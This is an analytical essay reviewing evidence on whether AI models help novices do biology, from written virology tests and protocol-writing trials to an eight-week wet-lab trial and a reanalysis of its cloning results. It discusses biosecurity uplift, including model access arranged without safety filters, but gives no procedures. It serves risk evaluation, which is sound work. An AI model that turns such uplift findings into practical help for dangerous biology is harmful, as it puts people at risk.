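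Novices' gain from using models rather than just the internet is too big to be chance, but VCT's search filter probably exaggerates it, because the filter made novices who had only a search engine almost certain to fail. They got 5.1% of questions completely right, barely more than the 3% or so they would get by tossing a coin for each of a question's five statements. Novices with models still did better when Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, so strict marking doesn't explain the gain.

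The lead over the specialists is much less secure. The novices worked on 60 VCT questions. Even if two people answered each question in each condition, the margin of error on 27.7% would be about 8 points either way, which is more than the lead. The specialists also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The scores of novices without models hardly changed as they worked, but a virologist might have made better use of the extra time. It is safer to conclude that the novices roughly matched the specialists than that they surpassed them.

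Matching them is remarkable enough for people who had never studied virology.

Novices with models did no better on one task, a long virology design exercise. They scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for novices without models, and the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given both groups the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. The result is weak evidence, since only about 15 people did the exercise and the instructions accidentally left out a required section. But it suggests that models help novices partly by finding the right document, and help less when novices already have it.

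### What a borrowed score says about skill

These novices reached a specialist's score on VCT, 27.7%, within the length of a study and without touching any equipment. A score at that level is therefore not enough to show that someone has practical skill, even if that person is a specialist. A virologist who scores 28% may well be excellent at the bench, but the evidence for this has to come from somewhere else, such as a record of successful experiments.

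The study doesn't show that unaided scores are unrelated to skill, because the novices' scores can fairly be credited to the models. Someone who passes a French exam with translation software hasn't shown that exams are a bad measure of French, only that the examiner should have taken the software away. The modest correlations among soldiers and medical students still stand. But the study does show that high scores no longer require the experience that usually accompanies them. The novices needed at most ninety minutes a question, whereas Collins talked with physicists for decades before he could answer like one of them.

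The participants' notes suggest that they didn't learn much biology. One wrote that answering a question about pathogens felt more like finding answers than learning the underlying principles, and another wrote that the understanding gained "wasn't very complex". A later test without the models would have shown how much they had retained.

For judging hazard, however, the joint score of person and model is more relevant than either score alone, at least for the parts of the work that consist of answering questions. Someone misusing biology could keep the model open throughout, just as a person who doesn't know French can use translation software to read a French letter.

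That joint score was often lower than the models' own. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices using models. On LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology research, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices using models scored 42.2%. The novices would have done better on these tests by copying the best model's answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Yet 83% of those with models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when models gave different answers.

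On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, higher than the best model alone at 21.1%. This may not be a real exception, because 27.8% of 18 questions is only five correct answers, and a few participants had found questions from the test posted online.

Deferring to the model is a good strategy on a test where the model is usually better than its user, but it is riskier in a laboratory, where one confident mistake can ruin weeks of work. The novices were poor judges of when they were right. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models scored about 45% on average, and those without scored about 35%.

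Zhang and colleagues studied only digital tasks and call the effect on laboratory work an urgent open question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that took novices into a laboratory, notes that earlier public studies had mostly covered planning on paper and looking up information.

### Protocols that look feasible

Writing a full protocol is closer to real work than answering a question, because the writer has to put every step in order and can't choose from a list of options. UK AISI asked people without the relevant expertise to write a protocol for a virology procedure. The odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people with leading models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

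Odds alone don't show how many of the novices succeeded. If 5% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, about 20% of the other group would have done so, but if 40% of the internet group did, the figure for the other group would be about 76%.

UK AISI scores the feasibility of protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. It checked the scale by having some protocols carried out in a laboratory, which ties the written scores to physical results in a way that most written tests can't. But if trained staff did the laboratory work, as seems likely, a successful result shows that the protocol works when skilled people carry it out, not that its author could follow it. UK AISI observes that non-experts generally find protocols hard to follow as well as to write.

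Anthropic ran a harder version with trained scientists in 2026. It asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure within 16 hours. Twelve of them used Claude Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Those with Mythos Preview earned on average 0.64 of the available marks, against 0.37 for those with the internet alone. (A summary of the results, *Section 2*, gives 0.27 for an internet-only group. Anthropic's comparison included two such groups from different trials, which may be the reason.)

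A protocol can score 0.64 and still fail. Anthropic also counted critical failures, meaning mistakes that would each guarantee that the whole procedure failed, and there were 18 places to make one. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The best protocol still had two, and nobody produced a complete one.

With an average of 4.3 failures, the writers passed about 76% of the 18 critical points. If mistakes were independent, only about one protocol in 140 would pass all 18 (0.76^18). Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable, but on the same assumption, an average of 1.8 would leave only about 15% of protocols free of critical mistakes. Mistakes probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so the share of flawless ones could be higher. Still, the average score can rise a lot while the chance of a working result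 stays close to zero.

The count could be too high or too low as a guide to physical work. A person at the bench may notice a fatal mistake and correct it, while someone handing in a document can't. But Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap, because the procedure is difficult for experts to carry out. The trial measured how well biologists plan with a model and didn't require them to make a plan work.

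As in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, it was hard to see what the humans added. The five protocols Mythos Preview wrote alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists' protocols.

Models seem to help more than they used to. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation*, a written trial of GPT-4, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. In Anthropic's trial, the gain was about a quarter of all the marks, though the tasks and marking differ too much for a precise comparison.

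### Specialists and generalists with the same model

If a model can supply specialist knowledge, specialists should have less of an advantage over other scientists when both use it. Anthropic tested this with six teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled at working with AI models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. All six teams used Claude Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease.

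Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. With so few teams, the ranking means little, because generalists would take the top two places one time in five if the two kinds of team were equally good. But the result would be surprising if specialist knowledge still gave teams a large advantage.

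Anthropic later repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, and this time the specialists did slightly better. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

The specialists' one remaining advantage, which matters for practical work, was that they noticed technical problems the model had missed, such as a trade-off between several resistance genes. In its wider testing of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A grader may overlook such an error in a polished plan, but an experiment based on the plan would probably expose it. Nobody grew the crops, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not check whether the designs in the Mythos 5 exercise would work.

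### When people get less than the model knows

A medical trial much larger than the biology trials found no benefit from using a high-scoring model, whereas those trials suggest that people get some, though not all, of what such a model can offer. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three models or whatever source they would normally use at home. Each participant read a description of a patient's symptoms, named the conditions that might explain them and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the answers.

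The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

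The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because people had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more later in only 7 of those. People's final choices were also only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. About 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with about 39% of those in people's final answers.

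Several differences could explain why the novices in the biology study gained so much and the people in the medical trial gained nothing. The trial used older models, including GPT-4o, and its participants were members of the public, whereas some of the biology novices had experience testing or prompting models. The internet alone is also far more useful in medicine, since a search for common symptoms turns up plenty of clear advice. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, so the size of the gap in the medical trial is a poor guide to models in late 2026.

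Bean and colleagues couldn't predict these failures from test scores. They gave the models medical exam questions on the same topics, and the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. They also had another model play the part of the human participants. These simulated participants scored better than real people did, and their scores correlated only weakly with the real people's results.

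The medical trial involved no physical work either, since participants only read about a patient. But they had to describe the problem to the model, which VCT doesn't require because its questions can be copied straight in. A beginner at the bench would also have to put the problem into words. Bean and colleagues' participants left out important details even with a written description in front of them.

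## What happens at the bench when novices are given a high-scoring model?

Novices with AI models roughly matched virologists on VCT, but that test involved no hands-on work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks and gave about half of them models that outscore specialists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial, the largest public test so far of whether such models help beginners with physical work.

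### 153 novices and five tasks

Most participants were undergraduates from the Boston area, and half studied a biological science. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and gave everyone four hours of general training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use both models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

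The first group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Active Site chose these companies partly because their models scored well on VCT and ProtocolQA, and arranged access without the usual safety filters. It blocked the other group from using every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in that group later admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any of the conclusions.

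There were five tasks:

- pipetting, which means measuring out very small volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, which means assembling pieces of DNA
- virus production, using a harmless virus
- RNA quantification, which means measuring how much of a particular RNA a sample contains

Active Site treated cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core series of tasks because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

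Participants knew what result they had to achieve but received no protocols and no instruction except in safety. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. Unlike people taking VCT, they also had to notice for themselves when something had gone wrong.

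Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together, so the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Active Site also registered its main outcome before the trial started. It later lowered the threshold for success in virus production because it had supplied too little material to meet the original one, but it made this change before anyone analysing the results knew who had used models.

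### The main result depends on nine people

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four.

The trial provides no evidence that models helped novices complete the sequence, but it is also weak evidence that they didn't help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

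When Active Site planned the trial, it expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were still far higher than the actual rates.

At the internet group's success rate, doubling the odds would mean that nine or ten people in the model group succeeded instead of five. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Even if models had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time. Active Site would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling.

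The successes were also concentrated in a few people. Participants could not attempt virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. If success at these two tasks had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have completed both. Four did in one group and five in the other, and the pattern remains when people who missed many sessions are excluded. Some novices were evidently good at several kinds of laboratory work, and with only nine of them, the result depended heavily on which group each happened to be assigned to. Active Site acknowledges in its own summary that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

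### Results on the individual tasks

More people succeeded at single tasks than at the whole sequence, so some of the single-task comparisons are more informative. The last column of the table shows the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so a number above 1 means the success rate was higher with models.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
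|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

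Some results suggest that the benefit in cell culture was real. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).

Active Site tested only whether models helped. A test that also allowed for harm would have given a P value about twice as high. Active Site also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, so the chance that at least one would look this promising by luck was higher than the P value. Models probably helped with cell culture, but another trial could easily find a smaller effect.

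The lack of any benefit in cloning is more surprising, because much of that task is choosing the right materials and checking DNA sequences, which seems like work suited to a language model. In the participants' conversations, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues later reviewed the transcripts and concluded that wrong advice may explain part of the low uplift.

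### An average effect of about 1.4

Each task gives a noisy estimate, so Active Site also combined all five in one statistical model. It assumes that participants differ in general ability, that tasks differ in difficulty, and that the effect of AI help varies between tasks but tends to be similar. The model therefore pulls an unusual result on one task towards the average of the others.

By this estimate, AI help would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at another task of the same general kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the effect is positive is about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, although the success rate in the trial was lower with models, because the estimate also uses results from the tasks on which the model group did better.

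Active Site chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and it generalises to a "typical" task from only five. Still, it is probably the best single summary of the trial. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate on the core sequence by 1.32 gives about 9%. Multiplying it by 2.35, the top of the interval for that sequence, gives about 15%, so the great majority of novices would still fail.

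The effect was much larger on written questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models of the same generation multiplied novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16. Even after conversion from odds to success rates, that is well outside Active Site's interval. Part of the difference must come from search filters like VCT's, since Active Site didn't try to choose tasks that were hard to look up. A high starting point also limited the possible gain in cell culture, where 55% succeeded without models, so even a perfect model could only have made success 1.8 times as likely. But this can't explain the results in cloning or virus production, where more than four in five of the internet group failed.

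### Further along, but not finished

A novice who nearly completes a task and one who never starts it both count as failures, so Active Site also divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the model group had got that far. The one exception was the last step of cloning. (Active Site's shorter summary gives 16 of 17 steps, presumably because it counts them differently.)

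The 21 of 22 comparisons that favored people with models are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so an early lead carries over into later steps even if the models give no further help. The first step of each task was also only the participant's own report of having started. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps is a fairer guide. For each of the four tasks, it gives a probability of between 81% and 96% that people with models tended to get further.

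This is reasonable evidence that models help beginners get started and keep going. Active Site argues that this matters because someone who gets further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible for a person with no deadline, but it assumes that practice or asking more questions would get them through the remaining steps. In cloning, the model group led at every step except the last, where it fell slightly behind, so a lead partway through does not guarantee that more people will finish.

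### How the novices used the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so the weak results aren't due to a general failure to use the models. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

One explanation is that a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, whereas a written reply can only describe these things. This fits the idea of somatic tacit knowledge. But the ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could split their votes for AI among several models, while YouTube has no close rival. The group with models also spent more time with them than with any other single resource.

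People who used models more were not clearly more successful. Use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of text) over the trial. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis, each standard deviation increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. The number of images people uploaded did not predict success either.

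These results don't rule out a useful effect of heavier use, partly because the interval is wide. The amount of use is also hard to interpret. People may ask a model more questions because they are diligent, which would make heavy use look helpful, or because their cells keep dying, which would make it look harmful. Only the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem.

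Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped. People seem to find it easier to believe in a model's advice on laboratory work before they have to rely on it. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the tasks were probably not harder for one group than for the other.

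Some of this may reflect poor use of the models. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. In reflections on the trial published by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, one of its senior researchers points out that such trials measure the model's ability and the user's skill with it together. If people get better at using models, or if other companies build easier tools around them, the same model could provide more help than it did in 2025.

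### A puzzle test predicted success at the bench

Active Site also collected test scores and laboratory results from the same people, which is rare. At the end of the trial, 127 participants took a nonverbal reasoning test that involved working out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.91 times the odds of having succeeded at cell culture (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 2.94).

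By a common conversion, this association is about as strong as a correlation of 0.3, similar to many of the correlations between written and practical exams in medicine. It is also about as large as the difference between the two groups, as novices with access to models had 1.8 times the odds of success at cell culture. A novice who was good at puzzles but had no model did roughly as well as a less able novice with one, though both figures are uncertain.

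The puzzle test contained no biology, so this finding is not direct evidence about VCT. But it shows that a score from a test with no physical work can predict a result at the bench, even for a task people usually learn by doing it.

Previous laboratory experience did not predict success, probably because the range of experience among participants was too narrow. Active Site had excluded people with real experience, and most participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale.

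The participants were also more able than the general public. They averaged about 115 on the reasoning test, compared with 100 for the population, so a typical participant would outscore roughly five people in six. People chosen at random would probably have done worse in both groups.

### What the cell culture result does to both arguments

Of the 76 people with only the internet, 42 succeeded at cell culture, though there were good reasons to think beginners could not learn it alone. Biologists traditionally learn it from someone who already knows how, and it depends on careful handling to avoid contamination and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy.

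Active Site's researchers write that this 55% success rate was much higher than they had anticipated, but they had assumed 53% when planning the study. They did overestimate success on the other core tasks. They expected 58.5% of the internet group to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did.

The cell culture result is some evidence against the view that tacit skill keeps untrained people from doing biology. Most of these novices, who had no teacher and no AI model, learned enough of the skill within eight weeks, and half had done so after about six and a half. This agrees with the estimate by Jia and colleagues that people can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision. Those who hold the tacit-skill view can reply that the trial supplied a working laboratory and suitable materials, and that completing a project is much harder than succeeding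 at one task. More than nine in ten novices in both groups failed to complete even the core sequence.

The result also counts against the fear that AI models will supply the missing skill. If most novices can learn cell culture from videos and practice, they don't need a model to succeed, and any danger in untrained people learning the technique existed before the models did. On this task, the models made success somewhat more likely and brought it forward by about six days.

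Cloning and virus production stopped most people. The success rates don't rule out hand skill as the obstacle, because both tasks mix decisions with physical work and a novice could fail at either part. People also had less time for cloning than for cell culture, because it became available later, and only those who had already succeeded with the cells could attempt virus production. The trial does show that how much a task seems to depend on trained hands is a poor predictor of how many beginners will fail at it.

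These results don't measure how likely a novice is to make something dangerous. The participants' work was easier than a real project because they did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and Active Site gave them separate tasks that they never had to combine. But they had only 156 hours and could not study at home, while someone with a strong motive could continue for years. Nobody knows whether these restrictions outweigh the advantages.

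### Three smaller pieces of evidence

Before Active Site published its results, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ran a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). The participants had to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, a task that took about three days. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone.

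On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would appear about a quarter of the time on the first attempt and about half the time over both attempts. The results are compatible with substantial uplift or none.

Staff also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write another prompt. This makes it hard to say what either group could have done alone. It also means that some people with o1 had an expert on hand to improve their prompts, which a novice working alone would not have.

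In the pilot's early testing, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to written exchanges with o1 seemed to solve this, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down. A written troubleshooting test is unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake, because the person who writes the question has already described the equipment.

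Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about statistical significance, because people vary too much, and concentrate on watching how uplift happens. Watching people is valuable, but random assignment of a large group is meant to deal with variation between them. They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without a model, if necessary by adding obstacles such as mislabelled samples. That would make uplift easier to detect, but if researchers choose obstacles because a model can overcome them, they will exaggerate how much the model helps with ordinary work, much as a search filter does for written questions. Active Site's experience also shows that if a task is too hard, almost everyone may fail in both groups.

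Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an even smaller trial, which the company ran in 2024. Eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Anthropic's model Claude and some with only the internet. The trial found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which left little room for the model to improve results.

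Anthropic took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people suggest. The evidence is weak because the study had only eight people and simple tasks, but Active Site's cell culture result suggests the same thing. Anthropic also helped pay for that larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had a seat on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design. The trial's result was less alarming than many experts had expected.

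The remaining evidence comes from UK AISI, part of the UK government. It states that in its internal studies, novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and mentions no comparison group. Without one, readers can't tell whether the model made the difference. This is a serious gap because most novices in Active Site's trial succeeded at cell culture without any model.

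UK AISI's finding about heavier use also differs from Active Site's, but the two may not conflict. Active Site's interval was wide enough to include a strong link between use and success. In both studies, people who persist with an experiment will probably ask more questions and succeed more often, even if the answers don't help them.

### No trials yet with newer models or experienced people

Active Site's participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the trial, and they did most of their work with models that developers have since replaced several times. No public laboratory trial appears to have used a model released in 2026. Later models score higher on VCT and may also be better at the cloning decisions that the 2025 models got wrong. The estimate of 1.42 is therefore out of date and most likely too low for current models, but written scores can't show by how much.

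Part of the difficulty is that models are released faster than trials can be run. METR notes that companies released four leading models while the trial was running, and that a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR piece proposes a trial about every six months, which would test several models at once and serve as a check on the written tests used in between.

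Money seems to be less of an obstacle than Ho and Berg suggested. By METR's figures, the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. Staff were scarcer than money, since a team of four had to work on the trial for more than a year. The next trial should be easier to set up, and Active Site has already measured what novices can do without AI.

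There also appears to be no public laboratory trial of AI help for experienced biologists. They might gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, or they might gain less because they already know much of what a model would tell them. METR warns that such trials will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for research that nobody has done before.

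But researchers could check whether virologists' written scores match their practical skill without devising new research problems, because the virologists could carry out established tasks like Active Site's. Researchers could run the same check on novices at very little extra cost by adding a short troubleshooting test to the next trial. Active Site gave its participants a puzzle test and a survey of their experience but reported no test of laboratory knowledge, so its data can't show whether novices who would have scored higher on one were more likely to get their cells to grow.

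## Was the obstacle missing hand skill or wrong advice?

In Active Site's trial, AI models that outscored virologists on written tests gave novices little help at the bench. The novices may have lacked hand skills that no written advice could supply. Or the models may have been capable of good advice, but the novices asked poor questions or couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. Or the models' answers may have been wrong.

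The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things about newer models. A better model can make fewer mistakes and may handle vague questions better, but it can't do much about a user's poor hand skills.

### What the trial itself suggested

A lack of hand skill can't have been a barrier to everything, since most novices in both groups succeeded at cell culture. The cloning results are harder to interpret because cloning involves both decisions and physical work.

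In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Active Site's researchers attribute much of the problem to the difference between how experts and novices ask questions. They note that experts write the questions on tests such as VCT and use technical terms. A novice may not know those terms, notice that an answer is incomplete or think of the right follow-up. The researchers suggest this may be why models have worked well alongside trained scientists in other projects. Results from written trials are consistent with this, since the best model alone often outscored the novices using it.

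However, the novices who used models most were not clearly more successful. Active Site's researchers think this suggests that using models well requires more skill than participants gained from four hours of training. It could also mean that the models could provide little more help.

The researchers also saw that models often gave wrong answers about cloning, but they did not establish how much damage this did. One reason, which METR mentions, is that finding the bad advice means going through hundreds of pages. Another is that, by Active Site's count, nearly everyone with a model who asked for cloning materials asked for the right ones.

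### A second look at the notebooks

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis that overturned this count. They looked at the part of cloning that needs no physical work, in which participants choose materials from a list and decide how to join them. Every later step depended on these choices. The team also expected a model to get them right if the user supplied enough context, and the participants' notebooks recorded what they had done.

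Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Active Site had coded 56 of those people as choosing correctly. Only 12 completed the task. On those figures, 44 people had the right materials and still failed, so a lack of hands-on experience looked like the main obstacle.

But many people had requested several materials, and Active Site counted a request as correct if it included the right ones. The notebooks showed that many of these people then used the wrong materials, so Rodriguez and colleagues re-coded each person by what they used in their last attempt. The table shows the results for the whole model group.

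| Outcome in the cloning task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right materials and method but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed were following a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Under the original coding, the success rate was 12 out of 56 (21%).

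Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may partly explain the low uplift. They describe 41% as an upper limit on the hands-on success rate, because nobody can know whether the people with the wrong plan would have failed at the bench anyway.

### What better advice could have changed

That caveat matters because the people who chose correctly were probably more able in other ways. Novices who scored higher on the trial's puzzle test were more likely to succeed at cell culture, so people who are good at working things out also seem to be better at hands-on work, or at least to learn it faster.

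If the 31 people with an unworkable plan had received the right one and succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who chose correctly, about 13 more people would have completed the task, for a total of 25 out of 77, or 32%. At half that success rate, the total would have been about 18 people, or 24%. In Active Site's results, 18% of the internet group succeeded at cloning. Correcting this one choice could have turned no uplift into anything from a small benefit to nearly double the internet group's success rate.

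Most people would still have failed to complete the core sequence. Four of the 12 who succeeded at cloning also completed the other core tasks. If the same share of 25 had done so, about eight people, or 11%, would have finished, compared with the actual 5.2%. Only 14 people with models succeeded at virus production, so the total could not have exceeded 14 without more successes at that task.

The 41% figure is also imprecise, since with 29 people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%. Coding people by their last attempt could also bias the results in either direction. A novice who started with the right materials, spoiled the physical work and then switched to the wrong materials would count as having chosen badly, even though they first failed at the bench. This would make hand skill look like less of an obstacle than it was. Someone who found the right plan just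 before the trial ended would count as a bench failure when they had run out of time, which would make hand skill look like more of an obstacle.

Another result from the trial provides a rough check that doesn't depend on the notebooks. Participants had to make two DNA products, and Active Site also recorded who had made at least one, judged by a slightly lower standard. In the model group, 22 people had, ten more than completed the task. These 22 had evidently managed the physical work at least once, and they make up 37% of the 60 who requested materials, so a substantial minority of novices had enough hand skill for cloning.

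On the other hand, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Some may have lacked time or made a poor decision later, but better advice about materials would not have helped them. Once the notebooks are taken into account, poor hand skill could explain a smaller share of the failures, but still many of them.

### Bad advice or no help?

Wrong advice from the models can't explain the internet group's low success rate in cloning, because Active Site had blocked that group from using models. The group succeeded slightly more often than the participants who could use them.

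Choosing the wrong materials could explain why the models didn't make cloning easier. It would help to know how often the internet group made the same mistake. If it did so about as often as the group with models, the models merely failed to prevent a mistake that novices make anyway, but if it did so less often, the models caused some of the mistakes. Active Site found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison used the generous coding that the notebooks have since undermined. Re-coding both groups in the same way would give a much better answer.

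A wrong choice in a notebook also doesn't show whose mistake it was. The model may have recommended the wrong materials, the novice may have left out necessary information, or the novice may have ignored good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues read the conversations too, and found that models often gave incorrect advice. This is evidence that the models were at fault, though novices share responsibility for incorrect answers to questions they asked badly.

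The other tasks did not all follow this pattern. In cell culture, for example, the models' instructions were usable. Rodriguez and colleagues chose a purely computational step where they expected models to be especially useful, so wrong advice was most likely to matter there.

SecureBio also had a position in this debate. Nine days before the reanalysis appeared, it published the essay in which Jia and colleagues argued that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. Nelly Mak is an author of both the essay and the reanalysis. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the coding, but the main finding is a count of what people wrote in their notebooks, which leaves less room for opinion than most evidence on this subject.

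### Newer models and badly worded questions

If the models' mistakes were a large part of the problem, newer models should help more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much less reliable when a prompt was poorly written. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

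The result on poor prompts may be the more important one. Novices will probably keep asking vague questions, and a model that answers them correctly removes part of the disadvantage of not knowing what to ask. This makes it hard to tell whether the user or the model is responsible for a failure, since the same novice with the same question might have failed in 2025 and got the right answer in 2026.

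Giving a new model the old questions from the trial can show that a particular mistake has gone, but only another trial can show how many more people would succeed. In a real conversation, each message depends on the previous answer, so a novice with a better model would soon have asked different questions. Some novices would have got further and then met problems that nobody in the trial reached. Even when the model's answer was correct, a novice might not have believed it, understood it or carried it out properly.

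Models in late 2026 still make poor laboratory decisions on harder problems. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, has 20 tasks built for the start-up Gamow Labs from real records in drug discovery and genomics. An AI agent gets the records a laboratory had at the time of a decision and must commit to a next step. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria.

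These scores are low partly by design, because the team reworked any task that a model passed too easily. The criteria also reflect what the laboratory decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice. Choosing materials for a standard cloning task is much easier than these tasks, so the low scores don't contradict the finding that newer models choose those materials correctly.

Reilly and colleagues also found that the models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could often give such a hint without noticing, but a novice usually couldn't, because novices don't know which detail matters. A model may therefore appear to know more when a specialist is asking.

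### What virologists expected of beginners

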